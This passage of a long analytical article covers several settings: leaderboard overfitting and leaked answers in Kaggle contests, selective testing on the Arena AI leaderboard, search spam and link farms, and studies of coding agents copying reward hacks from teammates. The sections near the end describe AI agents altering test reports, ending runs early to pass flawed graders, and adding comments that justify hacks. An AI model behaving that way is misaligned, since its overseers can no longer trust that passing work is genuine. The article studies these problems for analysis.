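Real contestants overfit far less than the attack shows they could. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most contests, the two scores agreed closely. The top entries showed somewhat more sign of overfitting, but the effect was typically small, for example less than one percentage point of accuracy.

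A contest on predicting voting outcomes had 35,247 submissions and only 696 public examples. The attack could have recovered nearly all the public answers with that many submissions, but Roelofs and colleagues do not list the contest as an outlier.

They list 19 outliers, and problems with the test data could explain all of them:

- In six contests, the organizers had not split the test examples at random. In one on brain recordings, they divided the data by person, so the two parts tested the models on different people.
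- In three, the whole test set had 500 examples or fewer. One of these had only 100 private examples, where a model with 80% accuracy would have a standard deviation of four points by chance alone.
- In most of the other ten, contestants knew which examples were public, or the organizers released the test data in stages.

Individual teams do sometimes overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson with almost 2,000 participants. The team in first place on the public leaderboard said it had "played" that leaderboard by semi-automatically adjusting its model's settings to raise its score. Its public score peaked sharply at certain settings, but its private score did not. The team fell to eighth on the private leaderboard, so its model was still among the best.

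### Does similarity between models explain it?

Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for the low level of overfitting. Contestants who use the public score only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are, in effect, applying the Ladder to themselves.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that similarity between models also limits overfitting to a reused test set. If two models get nearly the same examples right, a test set that happens to favour one will favour both. A thousand similar models therefore have fewer separate chances of a lucky score than a thousand unrelated ones.

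Mania and colleagues examined 66 models on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. They calculated how many models researchers could test on 50,000 images and still be 95% sure that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the truth. For models with average accuracy, the standard calculation gives 257,397. Accounting for the similarity between models raises this about fourfold. Under a stronger assumption, that models make mistakes independently on all but a set of easy images, the number reaches about 100 million. They acknowledge that this assumption isn't exactly true.

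By the same figures, similarity between models reduces the lead a winner gets from luck by about a third. Models that are wrong on 24.4% of images and agree on 85% have an error correlation of about 0.59. Among 1,000 equally good models like these, the luckiest would beat the average by about 0.40 percentage points, compared with 0.62 if their errors were independent. The lead is small mainly because the test set is large, though. With only 700 images, the same 1,000 similar models would produce a lead of about 3.4 points.

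Very high agreement can also be misleading, because accurate models agree on most images even when their errors are independent. On CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, Mania and colleagues measured 20 random models from an automated search for better network designs. The models agreed on 97.5% of the images, but at 96.8% accuracy, independent errors would have produced about 94% agreement. The error correlation is about 0.6, roughly the same as on ImageNet.

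Similarity between entries probably does more to limit adaptive overfitting, because the attack depends on entries that differ at random on every example. The vote gains much less when contestants submit variations of one good model. But this protection depends on how people normally work, and anyone can avoid it by deliberately submitting dissimilar entries.

Mania and colleagues studied only image recognition. The only evidence from Kaggle itself is an observation by Blum and Hardt in a contest on judging photo quality. When they repeatedly split the contest's private examples in two at random, the scores of the top 50 entries tended to rise and fall together, apparently because those entries failed on roughly the same photos. A direct test would compare contests that have the same test set size and number of entries but differ in how varied the models are. None of these studies did that,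 so similarity among models is only a plausible partial explanation.

Similarity among the models in a population reduces the range of exploits they find, but it can also make their best score more trustworthy by reducing how much luck inflates it. It doesn't help when all the models exploit the same mistake in the test.

### Leaked answers

Comparing public and private scores reveals only exploits that work better on the public part of the test set. If contestants obtain the answers to both parts, the two scores can agree perfectly.

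In a 2011 contest, 119 teams tried to predict which users of a social network were connected. The organizers had replaced the users' names with random numbers. Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, explain how they won by identifying the users:

1. They learned from the contest's forum that the data came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and collected their own copy of its public connections.
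2. They matched ten of the most popular users in the two data sets by comparing how much their followers overlapped.
3. They used those matches to identify the users' neighbours, then the neighbours' neighbours, and so on.
4. They looked up the answers for the pairs they had identified and used ordinary machine learning for the rest.

This method identified both users in 64.7% of the test pairs, and 95.2% of those identifications were correct. Once the team had a clear lead, it told the organizers what it was doing and offered to withdraw. The organizers allowed the method, and the team published it.

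Roelofs and colleagues included this contest among the 120 contests they studied, but not among their 19 outliers. So their finding of little overfitting does not mean that contestants rarely exploit the test data in other ways.

In a later contest, PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, asked entrants to predict how quickly animals would find homes. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the winning team had obtained test answers, probably by collecting them from a website, and hidden them in its code. It used only some of them, to keep its score believable. The team scored 0.912 out of 1 and won $10,000. Without the answers, it would have scored about 0.43 and finished in roughly 100th place.

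The private leaderboard didn't expose the cheating. Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth, found the hidden answers nine months after the contest, while helping PetFinder.my put the winning program into use. Kaggle then disqualified the team. PetFinder.my had hoped to use the program to improve pets' profiles, but stored answers about old listings would have been useless for new ones.

Organizers can sometimes replace a leaked test. In a contest on cancer treatment, a team found the test data and answers on a public website, and the organizers released a second test set.

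These leaks affected the results far more than ordinary overfitting did. Finding them depended less on the number of entries than on what particular people knew. Narayanan, for example, had already published a method for identifying users in anonymized social networks. Adding contestants with different knowledge makes it more likely that someone will find a leak, and because the highest score wins, a leak can decide the contest even if only one team finds it.

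### Private variants on an AI leaderboard

Developers of language models compete for places on Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model with a lead of D points wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

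Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI laboratory uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue. On the leaderboard, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time, and a model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best one's score. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

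A developer can gain from this in two ways. Some variants really are better, so choosing among them can raise the true value. Others just get lucky with the votes, which is the winner's curse again. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that luck inflates scores near the top of a leaderboard even when the test questions are secret, because the error comes from random sampling.

To measure how much luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. With the same margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

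Their simulation is less informative. They write in one passage that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. These figures would require very different amounts of variation between variants.

LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes arrive. They also argue that finding a developer's best model is a proper use of the leaderboard, and that any developer may test variants if the site has capacity.

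The operators are right that new votes correct for luck, though the correction takes time if the old votes still count. A 20-point overestimate based on 1,000 votes would fall to about seven points after 2,000 new ones. Even a small overestimate can change a model's rank when competitors' scores are close.

Collecting new votes does not correct for a model designed to please voters, because new voters would presumably like the same things. LMArena said that the version of Llama 4 on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). If the customization makes answers more appealing but no more useful, it is an exploit that will keep working however many votes LMArena collects.

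Private tests also give developers material to train on. With three variants on the site instead of one, Cohere's share of visitors' requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. When Singh and colleagues increased the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. Still, a developer who trains on requests from its private tests is adapting to the scorer as well as selecting among variants.

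Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every private variant's score and limit how many each developer can test, for example to three at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, requires neither. Developers may still test several variants under anonymous labels, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. If a model was tested before release, its score remains preliminary until it receives enough fresh votes.

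The rules also address the problem with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if the two versions differ. Developers can still release a model built to win votes. And because Arena doesn't require developers to publish private scores, outsiders can't tell whether a listed model was a developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

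## Search engine spam: many sites against one ranking rule

Arena can remove a model whose developer breaks its rules. A search engine has less control over who competes, because anyone can publish a page and try to get it to the top of the results. Site owners have exploited ranking rules since the 1990s, and search engines have kept fixing those rules.

*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defines spamming as any deliberate action meant to give a page an unjustifiably favourable ranking, "considering the page's true value". By that definition, spam is an exploit of the ranking rule. Spam was already common by then. Manual checks of samples from 2002 and 2003 found it on 7% to 8% of pages in two collections and on 18% of sites in a third. Some spam sites also ranked very high. In the group of 665 sites with link-based scores just below those of the top 86, almost 20% of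 the sites sampled were spam.

### Repeated words and hidden text

Early search engines judged a page's relevance largely by how often it contained the query's words. A standard formula multiplies a word's share of the page by its rarity across all pages. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears on 4 of 40 pages, so the page scores 6/30 × 40/4 = 2. Adding "apple" six more times raises the score to 12/36 × 40/4, or about 3.3, without adding any information.

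Some spammers repeated a few valuable words, while others pasted in whole dictionaries to catch rare queries with little competition. They scattered the words through copied news articles to get past filters for repetition. They also hid the text from readers by printing it in white on a white background, or sent the search engine a different page from the one visitors saw.

Search engines fought spam partly by relying less on information that spammers had corrupted. For example, web pages can carry a hidden list of keywords. Spammers abused these lists so heavily that search engines gave them little weight or ignored them, including the accurate lists that honest sites had written.

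### A link farm, worked through

Search engines also measured a page's importance by the links that pointed to it. PageRank, the best-known method, models a visitor who follows a random link on the current page with probability c, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the visitor spends there. If the web has N pages, the average score is 1/N.

A link farm is a group of pages that a spammer builds to raise the score of a target page. Suppose k boosting pages link only to the target, the target links back to all of them, and nobody else links to the farm. Write p for the target's score and b for the score of each boosting page. Then

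$$b = \frac{1-c}{N} + \frac{c\,p}{k}, \qquad p = \frac{1-c}{N} + c\,k\,b$$

The first term in each equation comes from random jumps and the second from links. Substituting b into the second equation gives

$$p = \frac{ck+1}{(1+c)N}$$

With 1,000 boosting pages and c = 0.85, the target page scores 851/1.85 = 460 times the average. Each boosting page scores only 0.54 times the average.

The links back to the boosting pages matter because most of the score they carry returns to the target. Without them, the target would score only 128 times the average. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) prove in *Link Spam Alliances* that no other arrangement of the same pages gives a single target a higher score.

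The target page's score grows almost in proportion to the number of boosting pages in the spammer's link farm. Adding more searchers to look for rare exploits usually helps much less. Once spammers know how to build a farm, its size depends on their budget.

### Why farms join together

Two spammers with 1,000 boosting pages each can cooperate by removing the links from their target pages to the boosting pages and linking the two targets to each other. This raises each target's score from 460 to 851 times the average.

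The combined score of all 2,002 pages stays at 2,002 times the average page's score. Before the alliance, the boosting pages had 1,082 of that total and the targets had 920. Now the boosting pages have 300, which they get from random jumps, and the targets have 1,702. The targets gain because they pass their scores directly to each other instead of sending them through boosting pages to get them back.

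Larger alliances do not always benefit everyone. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina consider ten farms with 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 boosting pages. Their formulas give these scores, as multiples of the average page:

| Arrangement | Target of the smallest farm | Target of the largest farm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate farms | 460 | 4,595 |
| Targets linked in a ring | 3,584 | 4,321 |
| Every target linked to every other | 4,152 | 5,200 |

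The largest farm loses by joining the ring, so its owner might leave or demand payment from the others for staying. If all the targets link to one another instead, every farm gains, and the smallest gains most.

A single spammer with 2,000 boosting pages and two targets could build the same structure as an alliance and get the same scores. The gain comes from combining pages, whether they have one owner or several.

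The link structures that raise PageRank the most are also easy to spot. In the two-farm alliance, the targets' combined score is 6.7 times what the boosting pages send them, and a search engine can look for groups with such a high ratio. Another method calculates PageRank a second time, with random jumps only to pages known not to be spam, which removes most of a farm target's score. In a 2003 index of 31 million sites, this method flagged about 25,000, and roughly 95% of them were targets of large farms. Spammers can avoid detection by building irregular farms, but these gain less PageRank.

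### Google's repairs and a year of product searches

Google has published the share of queries affected by some of its larger ranking fixes. In February 2011 it introduced Panda, a change aimed at sites with copied or low-value pages, and said it noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. Penguin, introduced in April 2012, targeted keyword stuffing and link schemes. Google estimated that ordinary users might notice its effect on about 3.1% of English queries.

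In March 2024, Google announced changes that it expected to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, and it later reported a 45% reduction. New rules prohibited mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings and buying expired web addresses to exploit their reputation. They also covered outside companies that publish pages on a respected site to benefit from its ranking. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's taxonomy had listed the trade in expired addresses 19 years earlier.

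These figures are hard to compare. The Panda and Penguin figures show how many queries changed, but not how much the results improved. The 2024 figure describes an improvement, but it relies on Google's own measure of quality.

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) monitored the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year in *Is Google Getting Worse?* Only a small share of product reviews on the web contained affiliate links, which pay a site when a reader buys something, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimized and showed signs of lower text quality. Google's updates noticeably reduced spam, but mostly for a short time.

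The study fits the idea that exploits return after each repair, though it could not show that optimization had made any particular page worse. Google's results also improved somewhat over the year. The data predate Google's March 2024 changes, so they cannot show whether those changes worked for longer than earlier repairs.

### Authors who copy the winner

Researchers outside a search company can rarely see why a site changed its pages, so Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) ran their own ranking competitions, described in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*. For course credit, 52 students took part in 31 contests, each for one search query and usually with five competitors. Over eight rounds, the students revised texts of up to 150 words to raise their ranking. They could see the previous round's texts and ranking but not the ranking rule.

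Losing authors gradually made their texts more like the winners'. In texts that lost at first but won later, the share of query words rose if it had started below the winner's. Other features also moved towards the winner's level, whether they started above or below it.

Authors who don't know the ranking rule can sensibly imitate the winner. Suppose an author believes that a text's score rises with its share of query words up to some ideal level and then falls. If a text with a 60% share beats the author's own at 30%, the ideal must be above 30%. Lowering the share can only hurt the score, so the author should move towards the winner's share. Raifer and colleagues prove that this strategy minimizes an author's worst possible regret under such a rule, when changes carry a small penalty.

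The imitation was regular enough to predict which texts would win next. A program measured how texts that had lost the previous round had changed relative to the last winner, and used this to predict whether each would win the next one. It was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 75.3% for predicting that every text would lose.

Copying top-ranked texts can also spread their faults, even when the ranking rule did not put those texts at the top. *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which Goren and colleagues planted texts at the top of the ranking. Some were irrelevant to the query, and others covered only one side of it. The students' own texts then developed the same faults.

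*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports the same imitation in contests that include AI agents. Evidence from the open web is weaker. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found that changes to real pages matched some of the patterns from the student contests, but could not establish that the pages' authors were trying to rank higher.

Imitation reduces variety, which can harm users even if every page is accurate. Suppose 60% of people who search for "jaguar" want the car and 40% want the animal. A rule that ranks pages by their probability of being relevant always puts a car page first. If authors benefit only from ranking first, they all write about cars, and the 40% who want the animal find nothing relevant. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, prove that this standard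 rule can be suboptimal once authors respond to rankings. A rule with some randomness can keep a wider range of topics available.

Another remedy is to penalize a page for resembling those ranked above it. Mordo, Reinman and colleagues tested this with 40 students, 15 queries and seven rounds. Half the contests ranked texts by relevance alone. In the others, the ranking rule filled each place after the first with the text that had the highest value of

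$$(1-\lambda)\,s(d,q) - \lambda \max_{d' \in T} \mathrm{sim}(d,d')$$

Here s(d,q) is the relevance of text d to query q, T is the set of texts already placed, and sim measures how alike two texts are. The researchers set λ to 0.5, which gave relevance and variety equal weight.

Students imitated winners less under the rule that penalized similarity, and their texts were more varied. The two rules put relevant texts first about equally well. When a winner lost first place under the relevance rule, it usually fell to second, behind a text that may often have imitated it. Under the rule that penalized similarity, it usually fell to third because the penalty pushed it down.

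*Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) shows, however, that two common ways of rewarding variety can leave no stable outcome, so some author always gains by changing a page again. The paper also presents rules that reward variety and guarantee stability. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) proves that a contest over several queries at once may never settle, even without a reward for variety.

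### One trained author against untrained rivals

In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing a trained policy with a population. They trained small language models to revise texts for higher rankings, then entered each in 30-round contests against four untrained models that followed written instructions.

Their training method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the higher-ranked of two texts and lowers that of the other. It learns from stored pairs, whereas a policy gradient method keeps sampling new texts.

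Mistral, the weakest of four models before training, had the best result. After training on texts from simulated contests, it won 60% of rounds against a mixture of other models, while its best rival won 11%. Five equal competitors would each win 20%. Training on separate revisions, with no contest, raised Mistral's share to only 29%, so learning from rivals' behaviour seems to have helped a great deal. Two other models gained much less, and Llama only tied with its best rival.

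The trained Mistral model did not seem to rely on faults in one particular ranking rule. It still won 44% to 58% of rounds under three rules it had not trained on, though a version trained with a different rule won only 27% to 29%. In most rounds, the first model's texts also stayed closer to the facts in the original document than its untrained rivals' texts did. Its advantage had shrunk by round 30, as the other models improved and the texts became more alike.

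These results give no evidence that a trained author does more harm than several untrained ones. But the researchers did not look for specific exploits, and checking a text against its source would miss many of them. Because the rivals were only prompted, the contest compares training with prompting more than it compares one optimizer with many.

### Mass-produced pages and AI-written answers

In 2005, spammers made pages with little effort by joining sentences copied from other sites. Language models can now merge the same sources into fluent articles. Three researchers at the South Korean search company NAVER tested how such articles affect search (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026, *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*). They collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions, then added as many as 20 AI-written articles per question, each combining several of the original pages.

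When AI-written articles made up 67% of the available pages, they filled about 80% of the top ten places, whether the ranker was BM25, a traditional word-matching rule, or a language model. Another model used the top results to answer the questions, and its accuracy hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model ranker.

The AI-written articles may have deserved some of their success, since about 67% of them contained a correct answer, compared with 52% of the original pages. The main loss was in independent sources, because 20 articles based on the same ten pages add no new evidence. Monitoring only the accuracy of a search engine's answers would not reveal this loss.

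The researchers also tried articles with deliberate factual errors. These took 19% of the top places under BM25 and fewer than 0.1% under the language model. The language model therefore kept the more harmful pages out of the top places but still favoured the merely repetitive ones. However, nobody had revised the false articles to get past it, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against a determined spammer.

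Site owners now also write for AI systems that answer questions directly and cite a few pages. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which adding statistics, quotations and citations made pages more visible in these answers. Useful statistics also raise a page's true value, but adding irrelevant or invented ones would be an exploit.

*CHASE* simulates many authors who adapt to the same AI ranker for 20 rounds:

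1. A language model ranks competing pages for each query.
2. A statistical model identifies the five measurable features, such as length or number of citations, that best separate the top 10% from the rest.
3. Another language model rewrites about 29% of the losing pages to bring those features closer to the winners' average, with instructions to preserve the facts.
4. A third language model periodically judges the quality of the pages.

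Pages that resembled the winners were only slightly better than others at the start, and the correlation between resemblance and quality weakened in all six subject areas. It fell from 0.20 to 0.10 for web queries and by an average of 0.07 across the six areas. When the researchers rewrote pages towards random targets in three of the areas, the correlation fell much less or rose slightly, so rewriting alone does not explain the decline.

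Average quality barely changed in several areas and rose in one, so the pages did not generally get worse, even though the features that won high rankings became a poorer guide to quality. The texts in the student contests became more alike, but the competing pages here hardly did, probably because the simulated authors copied a few measurable features and kept their own content.

The ranking was a reasonable stand-in for visibility in AI-written answers. When the same model wrote answers from these pages, a cited page had ranked above an uncited one about 85% of the time. Both 2026 studies are simulations with fixed rankers. They show that mass production and repeated adaptation can distort results, but they don't measure how much either tactic has distorted the AI answers people see today.

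### Differences from a reward model

Search engines keep changing their ranking rules, while a reward model often stays fixed during a training run. Each fix leads spammers to look for new techniques, so the long list of spam techniques cannot show that many optimizers find more exploits than one would on an unchanged scorer. A single policy might also find many exploits if someone kept repairing its scorer for 30 years.

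Spammers also have costs. If a link farm costs $500 to build and earns $20 a day, it makes a profit only if it survives for more than 25 days. A search engine could therefore discourage such farms by finding them within three weeks, even if the ranking rule stayed vulnerable. A policy in training has no such costs, so training can reinforce any exploit that raises its reward, however small the gain.

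Exploits also spread through payment. A consultant can sell one method to hundreds of sites, and a spammer can pay to join an alliance, so the number of sites is a poor estimate of the number of separate searches for exploits.

Honest sites also adapt to the ranking rule. Some search consultants help clients write clearer, better-organized pages, which improves both ranking and true value. But when spam pushes a good page down the results, its owner may have to copy the spammers' methods to stay visible. The page can then look heavily optimized even though its content is still useful, so signs of optimization alone are a poor measure of the harm exploits have done.

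## How exploits spread from one optimizer to others

A website owner has to notice a rival's exploit before copying it. Copies of a trained model don't have to notice each other's exploits, because they all run on the same weights. In the puzzle experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, training made one model cheat in 96% of its answers. If a developer ran 10,000 copies of that model on similar puzzles, they would all cheat without having learned it from one another. Retraining the model could likewise remove the cheating from every copy.

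Each separate optimizer has to find an exploit itself or copy it from another. Suppose a hundred searchers all start from the untrained model in the toy example, which produces exploit B once in 10,000 answers. On average, the first searcher finds B after each has drawn about 100 answers, and without copying, the last finds it after drawing about 52,000. If the searchers read one another's work, all of them could have B soon after the first discovery. Copying therefore raises an exploit's prevalence without adding to the group's coverage. It may lower coverage if searchers that have copied one exploit stop looking for others.

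A copied exploit usually does not become part of the copier's weights. A coding agent that borrows a trick from a teammate holds it in its *context*, the text the model is currently working from, so a fresh copy of the agent starts without it. Population-based training is an exception, because a weak learner copies a stronger one's weights.

### A branching model

Suppose each agent that uses an exploit shows its work to six teammates, and each teammate copies the exploit with probability p. Each user then passes the exploit to m = 6p new users on average, so if one agent starts, the expected number of new users in round t is m^t.

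| Chance that a teammate copies | New users per user (m) | Expected new users in round 5 | Chance that the exploit dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.08 | 100% |
| 15% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 30% | 1.8 | 19 | 19% |

When m is below 1, the exploit reaches an average of 1/(1 − m) users, including the first, and then disappears. That is 2.5 users when m is 0.6 and 10 when it is 0.9. When m is above 1, the exploit can still die out if the first few teammates happen to ignore it. Otherwise it spreads until most agents have it. The model then no longer applies, because it assumes a steady supply of new teammates.

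*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* contains a theorem of this kind for coding agents that work one after another. Each agent sees k earlier submissions that passed a flawed grader, then writes its own. The next agent sees only submissions that passed. Let x be the share of hacks among the passing submissions, θ₁ the chance that an agent writes a hack after seeing exactly one among its k examples, and u₀ the chance that it passes some other way after seeing none. When hacks are rare, an agent sees one with probability of about kx. It therefore writes a hack with probability kxθ₁ and passes without one with probability u₀, so the next share is approximately

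$$x_{t+1} \approx R\,x_t, \qquad R = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

A small share of hacks grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. Suppose an agent sees five examples and copies a lone hack 10% of the time. On easy tasks, where it passes honestly 80% of the time, R is (5 × 0.1)/0.8, or about 0.6. On hard tasks, where it passes honestly 20% of the time, R is (5 × 0.1)/0.2, or 2.5. The agent copies hacks at the same rate on both, but fewer honest submissions pass on hard tasks, so hacks make up a larger share of the passing submissions.

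The theorem has several conditions:

- The k examples are independent random draws from the previous agent's passing submissions.
- An agent's behaviour depends only on how many of its examples are hacks, and this relationship stays the same along the chain.
- No agent hacks without having seen a hack.
- Agents sometimes pass without hacking, so u₀ is above zero.

The result applies only when hacks are rare. If agents ignore one hacked example but follow three, hacks could die out when they are rare and still take over once they are common. Chance also matters, because each agent makes a limited number of attempts. If 5% of attempts produce a hack, an agent that makes 50 attempts has an 8% chance of producing none to pass on.

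### What coding agents copied from a teammate

The researchers at Meta and Duke University who proved the theorem also measured how readily agents copy one another. They had trained four models on a flawed grader and used two of them as sources: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which tended to alter the test report, and Gemma-3-12B, which tended to end the run early. Fourteen other models each joined a simulated team with one of these sources, saw three, five or ten of its passing submissions to other tasks, and wrote a solution to a new task. Their instructions did not mention cheating.

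With five examples, these shares of the new submissions were confirmed hacks:

| Model that saw the examples | Source altered the test report | Source ended the run early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.7% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
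| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Six other open models | at most 0.6% | at most 1.0% |

Exploits spread from small, openly available models to much stronger ones. The researchers think exploits that alter reports spread better than a bare command to stop the program because their code looks like reusable testing tools, while the command looks unrelated to the task.

A model with a low exploit rate may be refusing to cheat or failing to recognize the trick. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the altered test reports from code. But when the source of that code wrote it a plan in plain language, it used an exploit on 16% of problems at the first attempt. It used none when the planner had not learned to hack. Presumably it could follow an explicit instruction more easily than pick out the idea from code.

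Failure also made copying more likely. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated on its first attempt. The researchers then let it revise its work up to eight times on the problems it had failed. When it could see ten examples of altered test reports, it cheated at least once on 25% of those problems.

### Chains that outlast their source

In further experiments, six agents based on the same model worked in sequence. Only the first saw the source's submissions, and each later agent saw those of the agent before it. On the full set of 163 problems, the share of hacks generally fell along the sequence as agents passed on more honest solutions. The researchers then chose hard problems for each model, which it had solved in at most four of eight attempts without hacked examples. On these problems, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still altered test reports at a high rate late in the sequence.

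Early exits became more common along the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains, and later agents placed the command inside otherwise normal code and added comments that justified it. Qwen3-235B cheated in 16% of its submissions when given ten examples from the original source, but in 87% when given ten from the sixth agent in one of these chains.

Estimates of R suggest that the comments mattered. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, R was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example came with a justification and below 1 when it did not. The two groups of examples may have differed in other ways, so the comments may not explain the whole gap. Still, copying seems to select for persuasive versions of an exploit, much as training selects for high-scoring ones. A single policy is not under this pressure because its exploit only has to get past the scorer.

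The researchers tested the effect of dilution by adding honest solutions to the submissions that agents could see. From their estimates, they predicted that hacks would stop spreading once the added solutions made up about 53% of the candidates for sharing. Hacks increased with no added solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped sharing hacks by the third agent.

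A hacking agent's good record can also bring it more work. Several models that assigned tasks to a team chose the hacking agent more often than an untrained version of the same model. When another model had to combine four candidate solutions into one, almost none of the final submissions were hacks if at least one honest agent had passed the flawed grader. When no honest agent had passed, up to 43% of Claude Opus 4.7's final submissions were hacks.

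### Code review

If a reviewer checks submissions before the next agent sees them, R changes to

$$R_{\text{reviewed}} = R\,\frac{a_H}{a_N}$$

where a_H is the share of hacks that the reviewer accepts and a_N the share of other passing submissions that it accepts. With R at 3.40, a reviewer that accepts 90% of honest work has to let through fewer than 26% of hacks to stop a small share from growing. At the top of the confidence interval, the limit is 14%.

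The Meta and Duke researchers tested reviewers in teams where the source wrote plans and another model wrote the code. When the coder was asked to check its own work, every model cheated less often, but most still cheated sometimes. A separate reviewing model blocked most hacks, but most reviewers accepted more hacks when they knew the submission had passed the tests, and the strictest reviewer rejected some genuine solutions. These experiments measured which hacks reached the user, and none of them ran a reviewer inside a chain of copying agents, so the formula for R with review remains a prediction.

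### One accepted cheat in a shared record

The sources in those experiments had learned to cheat through training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied released models with no such training, in 17 experiments covering 20,111 agents. Each problem included one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

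Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that cheated after seeing an accepted cheat wrote their own code, so they had copied the idea rather than the text.

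Part of the contrast between 7% and 94% comes from the instructions. Teams read a sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, and in the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of team members cheated. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A later experiment kept the sentence and changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

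| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

This is the better evidence for copying, and the effect is still large.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop the next agent from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat and the reviewer's verdict, and still cheated in 59 of the 172 cases (34%). The rejected code still showed how to pass a test that honest code could not. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

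Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest teammate warned that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record. In teams with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. The gap shrank to 39% versus 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. This is consistent with the exploit being in the context rather than the weights. It could become lasting if a developer later trained a model on the accepted work.

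### Networks of 256 agents

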